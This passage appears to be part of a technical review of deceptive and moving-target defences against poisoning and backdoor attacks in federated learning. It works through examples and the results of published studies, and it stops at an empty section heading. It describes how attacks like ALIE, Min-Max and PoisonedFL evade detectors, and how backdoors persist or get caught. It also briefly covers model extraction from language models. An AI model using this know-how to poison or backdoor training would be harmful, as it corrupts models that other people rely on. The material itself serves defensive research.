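Ten clients with equal weight train a model, and one of its parameters starts at 2.00. Clients 1 to 8 are honest. Their data favour a value of 2.50, and each client moves the parameter a fifth of the way there every round. One attacker controls clients 9 and 10 and wants the value to be 1.00.

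In round 1 every client receives the genuine model. The eight honest clients each send +0.10, and the attacker's two clients each send −5.00. The server flags the attacker's clients and averages the other eight updates, so the genuine value rises to 2.10. The average of all ten updates is −0.92, which gives a decoy value of 1.08.

In round 2 the honest clients receive 2.10 and send +0.08. The attacker receives 1.08, so it sees that the parameter has fallen by 0.92. Its own contribution was −1.00, so it concludes that the other clients contributed +0.08 and expects them to do the same again. To reach 1.00 it needs to contribute −0.16, so each of its clients sends −0.80.

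| | Genuine model | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start of round 1 | 2.00 | None yet; the attacker receives the genuine model |
| Updates counted in round 1 | Eight of +0.10 | Eight of +0.10 and two of −5.00 |
| Value at the start of round 2 | 2.10 | 1.08 |
| Updates counted in round 2 | Eight of +0.08 | Eight of +0.08 and two of −0.80 |
| Value at the start of round 3 | 2.18 | 0.98 |

The attacker expected 1.00 and receives 0.98, so it has good reason to think it has succeeded. The honest clients see the parameter rise from 2.00 to 2.10 and then to 2.18. The server sees both sequences of values. It can also learn from the attacker's second pair of updates, which are much smaller than the first pair and suggest that the attacker believes it is close to its target.

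However, the decoy overstates the attack's success. The honest updates of +0.08 in round 2 came from clients that started at 2.10. If those clients had started at the decoy's value of 1.08, they would have been much further from 2.50 and would each have sent about +0.28. The poisoned parameter would then have risen to about 1.15 instead of falling to 0.98. An attacker with some clean data could train the decoy on it and notice the difference. The problem is likely to grow as the genuine model and the decoy move apart, because the honest updates then fit the decoy less well.

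Honest clients could solve this by training the decoy too, but only if they were willing to do extra work on a model that nobody will use. Otherwise, the server has to estimate the updates they would have sent. A server with a small clean dataset could train the decoy on it and use the result in place of the honest updates. A well-trained generator might do the same without such a dataset, which is probably the best reason to use a GAN. The abstract and the summary include no comparison between a GAN and a running average, so it isn't clear how much the GAN improves the decoy.

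### What clustering could contribute

The thesis combines GANs with clustering, which sorts items into groups of similar members without using labels. A common method, k-means, starts with a provisional centre for each group, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The thesis summary includes clustering in the decoy's design but doesn't specify what the server clusters, or whether one or both of the deception systems use it.

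Clustering could help to build the decoy by separating suspects with different goals. Suppose the server has flagged four clients and looks at two parameters of their updates:

| Client | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5.0 | 0.1 |
| B | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 5.7 |

A and B are pushing the first parameter down, while C and D are pushing the second one up. The average of all four updates is about (−2.4, 3.0), which resembles neither attack. If the server splits the updates into two clusters, it gets averages of about (−4.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 5.9) and can build a decoy for each group in which that group's attack appears to work. Each decoy would make the attack look more successful than it would be in a real system, where two simultaneous attacks would both affect the same global model. Separate decoys are also risky because an attacker who controls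 all four clients will see that they have received different "global" models.

The server could also use clustering in the detection step. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), the server tests each update on a small trusted dataset and records the loss, a measure of the model's errors. It then groups the clients by loss. For example, two updates with losses near 2.5 would be easy to separate from eight with losses near 0.3. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and another image dataset, this method gave higher accuracy than the plain mean, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, even when up to half the clients were malicious. It does not require the number of attackers in advance.

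These experiments covered random noise, reversed updates and changed labels, all of which tend to increase the loss. A backdoor is harder to detect this way because the model still performs well on clean data, so the attacker's loss may fall within the honest group. The paper leaves for future work how to adapt the method to systems in which only some clients take part in each round.

Clustering can also group clients by the kind of data they hold. Sattler and Samek (2021) do this in *Clustered Federated Learning* to find clients that can usefully train a model together, because a single shared model works poorly when clients' data differ too much. In a deceptive defence, these groups could help the server judge what a normal update looks like for each kind of client and make a decoy that would seem plausible to a suspect with a particular kind of data.

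### Three criteria for a decoy

The thesis evaluates its decoys on indistinguishability, credibility and viability. The university's summary does not define these terms or give formulas for them, but their ordinary meanings suggest a different test for each.

Indistinguishability presumably concerns whether an observer can tell a decoy from a genuine model. Cryptographers measure a similar property by the observer's advantage, which in this case would be

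$$\text{advantage} = \big|\Pr(\text{judged genuine} \mid \text{genuine}) - \Pr(\text{judged genuine} \mid \text{decoy})\big|$$

If an observer accepts 90% of genuine models and 30% of decoys, its advantage is the difference, 0.6. An advantage of zero means the observer does no better than guessing. The GAN's discriminator could serve as the observer, but even if its advantage is low, the attacker's might be high, because the attacker knows which updates it has sent and can compare models from different rounds.

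Credibility could refer to whether the attacker believes the decoys as a sequence over time. A genuine model from ten rounds ago would pass an indistinguishability test if the observer saw nothing else, because it is genuine. But it would not be credible to an attacker who had just sent a large update and expected to see the result. In the two-round example, the attacker expected 1.00 and received 0.98, so the decoy was credible by that standard, while a value of 2.18 would not have been.

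Viability is the hardest to interpret. It might mean that the decoy performs its task with reasonable accuracy, or that the server can keep up the deception for long enough, and with little enough computation, to be useful. A decoy could be accurate but impractical to maintain, for instance if the server had to train a new GAN for every suspect in every round.

These properties can conflict, because the server may have to make the decoy less like a genuine model for the attack to appear successful. For example, if the attacker is trying to ruin the model, a credible decoy should perform badly, which would make it less viable in the first sense. A single score combining the three criteria would hide these conflicts.

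### What the experiments found

The ICC paper's abstract and the thesis summary describe the results only in general terms.

| | ICC abstract | Thesis summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Model poisoning | Poisoning in "different scenarios" |
| Detection | No result | The system identified attacks effectively |
| Genuine model | Accuracy and convergence rate preserved | Impact of attacks significantly reduced |
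| Attackers | Resources depleted | Attackers actively repelled |
| Datasets | None named | None named |
| Share of malicious clients | None given | None given |
| Defences used for comparison | None named | None named |
| Measure of attackers' effort | None given | None given |

The missing details matter because a defence that works when clients have similar data can fail when their data differ, as the median did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Preserved accuracy is much stronger evidence that a defence works when the data are non-IID and the attacker is careful than when the data are similar and the attack is random noise.

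The findings about the genuine model also don't show that the decoy helped, since silent exclusion would have kept the same updates out.

A fair test would therefore keep the detector the same and change only what the server sends to suspects, comparing decoys, silent exclusion and removal. At least some attackers would have to respond to feedback, as PoisonedFL does. If accuracy were higher with decoys than with silent exclusion, the deception would explain the difference. Neither the abstract nor the summary mentions such a comparison.

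It is also unclear what the experiments found about the attackers. Silently excluding an attacker with a fixed plan would have depleted its resources as much as the decoy did. The two descriptions also suggest different outcomes, because attackers must stay to waste resources on a decoy, whereas repelled attackers presumably leave. Attackers could waste resources first and leave later, and the number of rounds before each one gave up would show whether they did.

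### Attackers that the detector misses

The server sends a decoy only to clients it has flagged, so even a convincing decoy does nothing against an attacker that escapes detection. That attacker receives the genuine model, and the server includes its updates in the average.

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes three attacks that try to escape detection by making harmful updates look normal. ALIE uses statistics about the honest updates to choose a plausible value for each parameter. If honest updates average +0.10 for a parameter and typically vary by 0.03, the attacker might send +0.07. Each change is small, but the attacker can shift every parameter at once. Min-Max limits how far the malicious update lies from any honest one, and Min-Sum limits the sum of its distances to all of them. Both are meant to defeat detectors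 that look for distant updates. All three attacks work best when the attacker knows a lot about the honest updates.

Detectors also have trouble with mixed attacks, in which some attackers try to cause a particular error and others try to make the model worse in general. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing methods often fail to identify malicious clients accurately and flag honest ones instead, especially under mixed attacks. It proposes a detector in which the server generates its own test data from how the global model has changed over many rounds. A better detector would make decoys more useful, but it would also improve removal and silent exclusion.

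Even a detector that rarely misses a malicious client may fail against an attacker who controls many. If it catches each one with 98% probability, independently of the others, an attacker with fifty Sybil clients has about a 64% chance that at least one will escape and continue poisoning the genuine model.

Late detection causes a similar problem. If the server needs five rounds of evidence before it flags a client, the attacker may have up to five chances to change the genuine model. A single large update can plant a backdoor if nothing limits its size, and sending the attacker a decoy afterwards will not remove it. The server would have to restore an earlier version of the model or clean the current one, and would need robust aggregation to limit the damage in the meantime.

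## What could decoy clients and planted bait add?

Decoy models do nothing against an attacker that the detector misses. Decoy clients and planted bait might help against such an attacker, because the server can use them before it suspects anyone. Decoy clients are clients that the defender disguises as ordinary ones. Bait is something the server puts into training because attackers and honest clients should react to it differently.

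No published study appears to have tested decoy clients against poisoning. Masse and colleagues deceive poisoners with counterfeit models, not clients. The case for decoy clients therefore rests on reasoning about how known attacks work. Researchers have, however, tested several kinds of bait, mostly against backdoors.

### False updates for an eavesdropper

A decoy client could mislead an attacker who watches other clients' updates. For example, in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the ALIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks had access to the updates of all genuine clients.

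In the earlier ALIE example, honest updates average +0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the attacker sends +0.07. Suppose there are eight honest clients and the defender adds four decoys, two that send +0.25 and two that send −0.05. The average of the twelve updates is still +0.10, but their standard deviation rises to 0.09. An attacker who intercepts all twelve will send +0.01, which is below the honest clients' average by three times their standard deviation. The server knows which clients are decoys and ignores their updates, so the malicious update stands out. Because the decoys balance each other, the attacker can't tell from the new global model that the server left them out.

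False updates from decoy clients can mislead an attacker only if it can see individual updates, which an encrypted connection to the server normally hides. PoisonedFL doesn't need to see them because it estimates honest updates from successive global models. A decoy client could influence that estimate only if the server included its false updates in the global model, which would also distort the model for everyone else. Attackers that send random noise or train on mislabelled data don't use other clients' updates, so false ones would not affect them.

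### A lure for attackers who take over devices

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) distinguishes attackers who take over genuine clients from attackers who add fake ones. Earlier research had tested only these two extremes. The paper describes a range of mixtures between them, including attackers who buy infected devices from a botnet. According to the paper, large numbers of fake clients are unrealistic in sophisticated applications such as Gboard and Siri, but possible in systems built on third-party code.

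A decoy client could attract an attacker looking for devices to take over. As with a network honeypot, any login to the decoy or change to its software is a sign of an intruder. The defender could then study the updates the intruder sends from the decoy and look for similar ones from other clients.

The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many decoys there are. If 100 of 10,000 devices are decoys and an attacker compromises 50 devices at random, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is a decoy. With 500 decoys, the chance is about 92%. The defender could improve the odds by making decoys easier to break into than genuine devices, but a device that is too easy may look suspicious. Decoys would also be hard to disguise in a small federation. Twenty hospitals training a model together probably know each other, so an unfamiliar twenty-first would attract attention.

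A lure has no effect on attackers who don't need to break in, such as genuine participants who turn hostile or attackers who register their own fake clients.

### A client that the server knows to be honest

A decoy client could also train honestly on clean data, so that the server has at least one trusted update to compare with other clients' updates. FLTrust already does much the same with a small clean dataset at the server, without disguising anything. Disguising the reference client would help only if attackers might otherwise tamper with it or imitate it.

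A trusted reference could expose attackers whose updates look very different from honest ones, such as those who reverse the sign of their updates. It would help much less against a careful attacker, because honest updates also differ from each other. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the updates of 100 clients that held very different shares of CIFAR-10. The one malicious client sent slightly smaller updates than most honest clients. Existing detectors most often flagged honest clients whose updates were large and variable.

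The reference client also needs realistic data. Li, Gu and colleagues assume that the server has no data like the clients', which is often why people use federated learning. A defender with such data could spread them over several decoy clients to measure the detector's errors. For example, if the detector flagged 5 of 20 decoys known to be honest, its false-alarm rate for clients with similar data would be about 25%. The defender could use this rate to estimate how many honest clients a deceptive defence was likely to target by mistake, though the measurement itself wouldn't deceive an attacker.

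### Bait in the global model

*RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023) comes closest to bait for attackers who want to reduce a model's overall performance. The server sends each client an altered aggregate of past updates and judges the client by its reply. An honest client's reply depends on its own data, whereas many attackers calculate theirs from what the server sends, so the alteration can help the server tell them apart. The server scores each client's trustworthiness over several rounds, so it is less likely to treat a client as malicious because of one odd reply. In tests on four datasets, RECESS lost less accuracy to recent attacks than seven other defences.

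Li, Gu and colleagues describe a similar method in which the server sends out a scaled and altered aggregate. They object that it relies on the attacker trying to reduce accuracy, which a backdoor attacker avoids. It also compares updates parameter by parameter, so it can give wrong results when data is non-IID.

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) uses bait designed specifically for backdoors, based on an observation about models with two of them. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Li and Dai taught a model to misclassify cars in front of striped walls, then stopped and planted a second backdoor with a different trigger but the same target label. The first backdoor survived, whereas ordinary training soon erased it when there was no second one. Li and Dai explain that both triggers produce images unlike the normal examples of the target class, so training the model to give unusual images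 that label helps preserve any earlier backdoor that did the same.

The server uses this effect by planting a harmless backdoor of its own, called an indicator task. It takes images from an unrelated dataset and gives each a random label from the real task. In a model that recognises vehicles and animals, for instance, it might label a picture of a mushroom as a ship. Before each round, the server trains the global model $w_t$ on this indicator dataset $D_o$ by minimising

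$$L(w; D_o) + \lambda \lVert w - w_t \rVert_2$$

The first term is the model's error on the indicator images. The second keeps the new model close to the old one, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The server then sends the new model to all selected clients. Honest training should erase the indicator task, while backdoor training should preserve the part that shares the attacker's target label.

When the clients return their models, the server tests each one on the indicator images. If $\alpha_i$ is the model's accuracy on the images with label $i$, the server rejects the model when

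$$\max_i \alpha_i > \varepsilon$$

Li and Dai set the threshold $\varepsilon$ at 95% for CIFAR-10. The label with the highest accuracy also suggests which class the attacker is targeting. The server doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or have any of the clients' data.

For the CIFAR-10 tests, Li and Dai used 100 clients with very different data and selected ten in each round. One attacker took part in every round for 250 rounds. They tested 48 set-ups, combining four training methods for the attacker, four kinds of trigger and three starting times. In the best case, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.2% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 15.0% of honest ones. The backdoor then worked 15.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% without a defence. In the worst case, it caught only 16.8% of malicious updates. Across all set-ups, the final backdoor worked at most about 34% of the time, but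 the server wrongly rejected 15% to 41% of honest updates.

### A watermark that attackers erase

Li, Gu and colleagues attribute many of these false alarms to the fact that neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. An honest client's model might classify nearly all the indicator images as ships. It would then score close to 100% on the images the server had labelled "ship", so the server would reject it.

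Coward reverses BackdoorIndicator's test, so a high score counts in the client's favour. It relies on the finding that planting a second backdoor with a different target label weakens the first. The server plants a watermark, its own trigger that makes unrelated images receive a chosen label. Honest training leaves much of the watermark intact, but an attacker who plants a backdoor with a different target tends to erase it. The server rejects a model if fewer than 5% of the watermarked images still receive the chosen label.

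The table shows results with one attacker and the most uneven data that Li, Gu and colleagues tested. The first figure in each pair is the share of malicious updates the method caught, and the second is the share of honest updates it wrongly flagged. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes.

| Dataset | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
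| CIFAR-10 | 62% / 38% | 93% / 31% | 99% / 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% / 33% | 76% / 44% | 98% / 9% |
| EMNIST | 9% / 32% | 96% / 46% | 98% / 8% |

Coward also worked against many attackers. When 70% of CIFAR-10 clients were malicious and shared one goal, it caught all their updates and wrongly flagged 11% of honest ones. When the attackers used different triggers and targets, it caught 86% of their updates.

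Li, Gu and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the watermark and tried to restore it by planting a similar one. The attacker didn't know the watermark's label, so it guessed a new one every round. Detection fell from 100% to 62.5%, but the backdoor worked only 22.9% of the time in the global model, compared with 91.2% without a defence. The imitation watermark interfered with the attacker's own backdoor, just as the backdoor interferes with the server's watermark. An attacker who could work out the label from the model itself might do better.

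Both methods test clients more than they deceive them. Every client receives the same model, which the server builds on in the next round. The attacker therefore works against the real target and sees nothing to suggest that a failed attack has succeeded. The server hides the bait, but hiding it doesn't by itself give the attacker a false belief or waste the attacker's effort.

The methods avoid the problem with honeytokens in federated learning. Every client trains on the bait, but honest and malicious clients change it in different ways. A server could use that difference to decide which clients should receive a decoy model, although it would still need another way to detect attackers who don't use backdoors.

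### Questions about the device

*FedChallenger* (Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the server question clients directly. Before training starts, the server asks each client for details such as its processor speed, memory, fan speed and the size of its data folder. It also asks for hashes of randomly chosen data points. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it almost always changes if the data change. The server stores the answers and later repeats a random selection of the questions.

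The server multiplies a client's trust score by a fixed factor after each acceptable answer, divides it by the same factor after each wrong one, and excludes the client if the score falls below a threshold. If the score starts at 1, the factor is 2 and the threshold is 0.2, the server excludes a client after three wrong answers in a row, which reduce its score to 0.125. The clients can question the server in the same way. As a second defence, the server compares the directions of the remaining updates and trims those that fit poorly with the rest.

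The questions could catch an attacker who takes over a device after it has enrolled and changes its data or hardware. They would not catch a client that was hostile from the start, because its first answers become the standard for later ones. They would also miss an attacker who leaves the data alone and alters only the update. An attacker could also train on different data and use a saved copy of the original to answer the questions. Moyeen and colleagues' proof of the method's robustness assumes that malicious clients give wrong answers, but these last three attackers don't need to.

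Moyeen and colleagues report accuracy 3–10% higher than the closest competing method under attack. They simulated 100 clients on a single laptop, with attackers that replaced model parameters with random values or changed labels at random. In additional experiments, they varied the share of attackers, the batch size and the learning rate, but did not test the questions and the trimming separately. The trimming could account for much of the improvement, since it is designed to remove the kind of updates that random parameters produce. FedChallenger also does not deceive attackers, because they know that the server is questioning them.

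### Misleading a data thief

Clients can use deception too. A server that follows the rules of federated learning may still try to reconstruct a client's private images from its updates. The server starts with a random image, calculates the update that image would produce, and adjusts the image until that update matches the client's real one. *SpooFL* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2026) gives such a server convincing images of something else.

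The client uses a generator that others have trained on an unrelated collection of photographs, after excluding any classes that overlap with its own data. It then adjusts the generator's inputs, $z$, until training on the artificial images changes a model in nearly the same way as training on the private ones:

$$\min_z\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \mathcal{T}_{\text{gen}}^{(t+n)}(z) - \mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}^{(t+m)} \big\rVert^2$$

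Here $\mathcal{T}_{\text{gen}}$ and $\mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}$ are the successive states of a model as it trains on the artificial images and the real images, respectively. The offsets $n$ and $m$ allow one sequence to run ahead of the other. The client prepares the artificial images in advance and uses them for federated training. A server that reconstructs the client's training data will recover pictures with no obvious connection to the real task.

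Baglin and colleagues measured leakage by running the reconstructed images through a classifier trained on the private dataset. They multiplied its average confidence in the true class by the number of classes. CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contains larger photographs, both have ten classes, so a classifier that could not tell the classes apart would score about 1.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | STL-10 accuracy | STL-10 leakage |
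|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.83 | 56% | 3.48 |
| Random noise added to updates | 63% | 2.35 | 48% | 1.70 |
| Updates reduced to a few values | 56% | 3.07 | 44% | 1.49 |
| SpooFL | 63% | 1.69 | 48% | 1.70 |

SpooFL clearly beat random noise on CIFAR-10, with less leakage at the same accuracy, but the two were equal on STL-10 by these measures. SpooFL reduced accuracy by 10 and 8 percentage points on the two datasets. Leakage stayed above 1, perhaps because SpooFL replaces each private image with one from the unrelated class it most resembles. These scores measure how much the reconstructions reveal about the private data, not whether an attacker would believe the images were real, so they don't test the claim that SpooFL deceives attackers.

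Success against data theft does not carry over to poisoning. A data thief wants information, so the defence has worked if the thief leaves with the wrong images. A poisoner wants to change the model. Even if it is completely wrong about its progress, its update does damage unless the server also excludes that update.

A data thief also has much less chance to check its results than a poisoner does, because it doesn't have the private images for comparison. A poisoner can run the model it receives on its own data and see whether its trigger works. A client that uses SpooFL doesn't need to identify the thief, since it can send the same misleading updates to everyone, but a server that sent every client the same counterfeit model would ruin the training for the honest ones.

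*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) applies a similar idea to model extraction, in which an attacker repeatedly queries a commercial language model and trains a copy on the answers. When the queries look suspicious, the defence adds accurate references to useless topics, such as obsolete medical theories, so that the attacker uses its limited queries on them. Across medical, financial and legal tests, this reduced the copy's agreement with the original by an average of 6.2% without making the original less accurate for legitimate users.

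## Does constantly changing the system slow an attacker?

An attacker who has worked out that the server combines updates with the median can design updates that shift the median. That work may be useless if the server uses a different rule in the next round. Moving target defence keeps changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

A decoy model gives the attacker a false belief, whereas moving target defence leaves it uncertain. The attacker may know every option the defender chooses from without knowing which comes next, so discovering the defence doesn't defeat it. In its simplest form, the defence treats all clients alike, so the server doesn't need to identify suspects, and every client receives the genuine global model. The drawback is that the attacker receives it too and can see after each round whether its update had any effect.

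*Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) divides the design of a moving target defence (MTD) into what to change, how to change it and when. A proactive defence changes the system on a schedule, such as every round, while a reactive one changes it only when there are signs of an attack. In federated learning, researchers have tried changing the aggregation rule, the connections between participants, and which clients take part.

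Much of this work concerns decentralised federated learning, which has no central server. Each participant, or node, trains a model, sends it to its neighbours in the network and combines the models it receives with its own.

### Choosing a rule at random

Suppose a server has three robust aggregation rules, A, B and C, and picks one at random each round. Without an attack, training would raise one parameter by 0.10 per round. The table gives illustrative figures for how much the parameter changes when the attacker sends different poisoned updates.

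| Poisoned update | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Average with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to defeat A | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Defeats A and B | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Defeats all three | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the server always used rule A, an attacker who knew this would send the first update and lower the parameter by 0.10 every round. If the server instead picks a rule at random each round, the same update succeeds in only a third of rounds, and the parameter rises by 0.02 on average. But the last update gets past whichever rule the server picks.

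Random choice may still slow this attacker down. The last update is weaker than the first because it has to get past three rules instead of one, so lowering the parameter by 1.0 would take 20 rounds instead of 10. Random choice would cause no delay if the attacker could get past all three rules without weakening its update.

Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *MixTailor*, prove a general version of this result. Let $M$ be the number of rules and $q$ the number that an attack defeats. Let $h$ be an upper limit on the harm done in a round with a defeated rule, and $b$ the least progress made in a round with any other rule. As long as the combined updates don't vary too widely, training still moves in the right direction on average if

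$$\frac{M}{q} > 1 + \frac{h}{b}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.10 and $b$ is 0.08, so the right-hand side is 2.25. An attack that defeats one rule gives $M/q = 3$, which meets the condition, while an attack that defeats two gives 1.5, which does not. If an attack defeats every rule, $M/q$ is 1 and the condition never holds.

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues tested the method with twelve participants, two of them malicious. The attackers sent the average of the honest participants' updates, reversed and multiplied by a factor they could choose. A small factor defeats Krum, while a large one defeats the median. The server chose from 64 rules, made up of 16 versions of each of four basic types. Versions of one type probably share most of their weaknesses, so the pool was less varied than its size suggests.

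In a test on MNIST, the attacker tried four factors in every round and sent the most damaging one. Accuracy was about 92% with random choice, compared with 83–85% for Krum and 85–87% for the median. A server that knew which participants were honest reached nearly 98%. However, the attacker facing random choice only guessed a rule each round and picked the most damaging factor against it. It did not look for an update that would work against the whole pool, the case in the last row of the table. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues describe that search mathematically but leave efficient methods for it to future work.

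Other research suggests that such updates exist. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) found that updates designed for one rule also work against others, to varying degrees. *XFED* (2026) describes a class of attacks that do not use the server's rule and aim to succeed against many rules. One example is PoisonedFL, which worked against eight defences without information about which one was in use. It measures its progress over 50 rounds, so it would respond to the average effect of a changing set of rules. Xie and colleagues did not test a server that switched defences, but switching among those eight would probably not stop the attack.

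The server could also keep its list of rules secret, a version that *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024) considers. Secrecy makes it harder to tailor an update to the rules, but it doesn't affect an attacker who ignores them.

### Switching rules in a decentralised network

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized Federated Learning through Moving Target Defense* (Ye, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, let each node switch between three aggregation rules, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. In the proactive version, honest nodes changed rules at random every round. In the reactive version, a node that detected a malicious neighbour or received a warning about one changed its rule and left out the suspect's model.

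Ye used ten nodes, all connected to each other and holding similar data, and trained them for ten rounds. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. One, five or eight nodes were malicious and added noise to their models. Ye measured the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

Proactive switching generally did better than reactive switching. It helped on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 when one node was malicious, but had little effect on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the number of malicious nodes grew. This is unsurprising because all three rules need an honest majority. When eight of ten nodes are malicious, every rule in the pool is likely to fail, so switching between them does not help.

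Switching added negligible processor, memory and network use for the nodes that run the defence, but this does not show that attacking the system takes a lot of resources.

Even the benefit with one malicious node may come from the robust rules themselves rather than from switching, because Ye compared the defence with plain averaging. A better comparison would include nodes that used one robust rule, such as the median, in every round. Feng and colleagues, including Ye, later made this comparison using non-IID data and found that switching rules alone did about as well as keeping one rule throughout.

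### Changing the connections

Feng and colleagues had more success changing the connections between nodes. Each node scores the models it receives, drops neighbours with poor scores and connects to nodes with better ones.

The scoring has to work with non-IID data. In a small demonstration on MNIST, Feng and colleagues compared two honest models and one trained on mislabelled images. When the nodes had similar data, the honest models had a similarity of 0.75 to each other and about 0.5 to the malicious one. With non-IID data, the figures were 0.59 and 0.54, which are too close to separate reliably. Each node therefore also tests its neighbours' models on some of its own data and runs a clustering algorithm on the scores. If the scores form more than one group, the node treats this as a possible attack and uses the gap between groups to decide which neighbours to drop.

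The main experiments used ten nodes and ten rounds, with one to seven malicious nodes. The table gives the honest nodes' average F1 scores with non-IID data when the attackers added noise to their own models.

| Dataset | No attack, plain averaging, all nodes connected | Five malicious nodes, fixed rules and connections | Seven malicious nodes, changing connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | About 0.1 | 0.95 |
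| FashionMNIST | 0.82 | About 0.1 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | About 0.1 | 0.70 |

Changing the connections also worked well against mislabelled data. It was less effective against backdoors, which succeeded more often as the number of malicious nodes grew. Models with backdoors perform normally on clean data, so their scores overlapped with those of honest models. *Improving the Model Robustness of DFL in Non-IID Environment* (Zeng, 2024), a thesis on the same design, reports the same weakness after 1,020 experiments.

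Oddly, honest nodes scored higher on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven attackers than with none. Feng and colleagues attribute this to nodes choosing partners with similar models, which reduces the problems caused by non-IID data. But when seven of ten nodes are malicious, an honest node has at most two honest partners, so it may be doing well mainly because it trains almost alone. The study did not test this by including nodes that trained entirely alone. The comparison matters because *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) found that Krum and two other robust methods did not consistently beat training alone. The high scores may also depend on network size, since the defence scored only about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with twenty nodes, six of them malicious.

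We can infer little from these results about the value of uncertainty, because the nodes change their connections to drop malicious neighbours, not at random to confuse an attacker. This is a local form of removal. An attacker that knew exactly when the connections would change would still lose them if its model scored badly.

Changing connections also gives attackers something new to manipulate. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning* considers attackers who spread false information about the network to influence which devices learn from each other. Ye's reactive defence has a similar weakness. Nodes exclude any node named in a warning, so a malicious node could send false warnings about honest ones. Ye did not test this, only attackers who added noise.

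### Changing who takes part

In *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack*, Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues (2025) change the list of participants every round. They use mobile edge computing, in which base stations near the devices help combine models. They simulated ten devices in moving vehicles, training a shared model to recognise denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. A poisoning attacker took over two to four of the devices.

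The defence tries to detect the takeover before the device sends a poisoned model. A neural network uses the traffic reaching each device to predict whether that device will send a malicious model in the next round. A second system, trained by trial and error, chooses the participants. Its training rewards high accuracy and short delays, and penalises including any device with a predicted risk of at least 75%.

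Kianpisheh and colleagues tested the defence against two attacks and averaged their results over 25 runs. In one attack, malicious devices sent models far from the global model, and the defence excluded 92–96% of them. In the other, ALIE, malicious models imitate honest updates. The defence excluded 87–94% of these malicious models, although ALIE did little damage even without a defence.

The table shows accuracy in recognising denial-of-service attacks during the more destructive poisoning attack.

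| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poisoning | 92% by the fifth round |
| Poisoning, no defence | 15% in the first round, falling to 5% |
| Poisoning, two devices blocked at random each round | Up to 57% |
| Poisoning, participants chosen using predictions | Up to 88% |

The comparison with random blocking shows that the large improvement came from predicting which devices were malicious rather than from unpredictability. Random blocking is just as unpredictable, but it removes malicious and honest devices at the same average rate. If two of ten devices are malicious and the server blocks two at random, it has only a 1 in 45 chance of blocking both attackers. Blocking four devices at random gave lower accuracy than blocking two, probably because it removed more honest ones.

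In a separate test of its predictions, the chosen network missed 27% of attacks and flagged 24% of normal traffic as attacks. The complete defence excluded a larger share of malicious models than that miss rate suggests, perhaps because it also dropped some devices whose risk was uncertain. That would exclude more honest devices too. The method also works only if the attacker takes over devices through the network, because a device whose owner is hostile would show no unusual traffic.

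### Did the attackers lose any time or effort?

None of the three studies measured whether constantly changing the system slows an attacker. Feng and colleagues reported the F1 score and the success rate of backdoors. Ye added measurements of computing and network use, but only to assess the defence's overhead. Kianpisheh and colleagues measured how long devices, not attackers, took to receive an updated model and recognise a denial-of-service attack.

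The attacks they chose would not have shown much delay anyway. The attackers added noise, changed labels, planted a fixed trigger or followed a set formula. None of them planned around a particular aggregation rule, network or list of participants, so they had no knowledge of these that could become outdated. Feng and colleagues similarly note that their noise attack could not reveal any advantage of switching rules.

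Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues come closest to measuring the attacker's effort, but only in theory. They argue that designing an attack against a whole pool of rules takes at least as much computing as designing one against each rule separately, so the computing needed rises with every rule the server adds. This applies to an attacker who wants to defeat every rule, but by their own formula, defeating only some of them can be enough. An attacker who ignores the rules avoids the design work altogether. Their experiment also kept the attacker's computing roughly constant by having it plan against only one rule per round. They measured computing time only for the server, which took about 5.0 milliseconds per round to combine the updates with random choice, 2.2 with Krum and 0.15 with the median.

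A test of delay would count the rounds an attacker needs to reach its goal, first against a fixed system and then against a changing one. It would also have to run for longer than the ten rounds that Ye and Feng and colleagues used, because an attack that needed thirty rounds to succeed would look the same after ten as one that had failed.

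## How much effort does the attacker lose, and how should that be measured?

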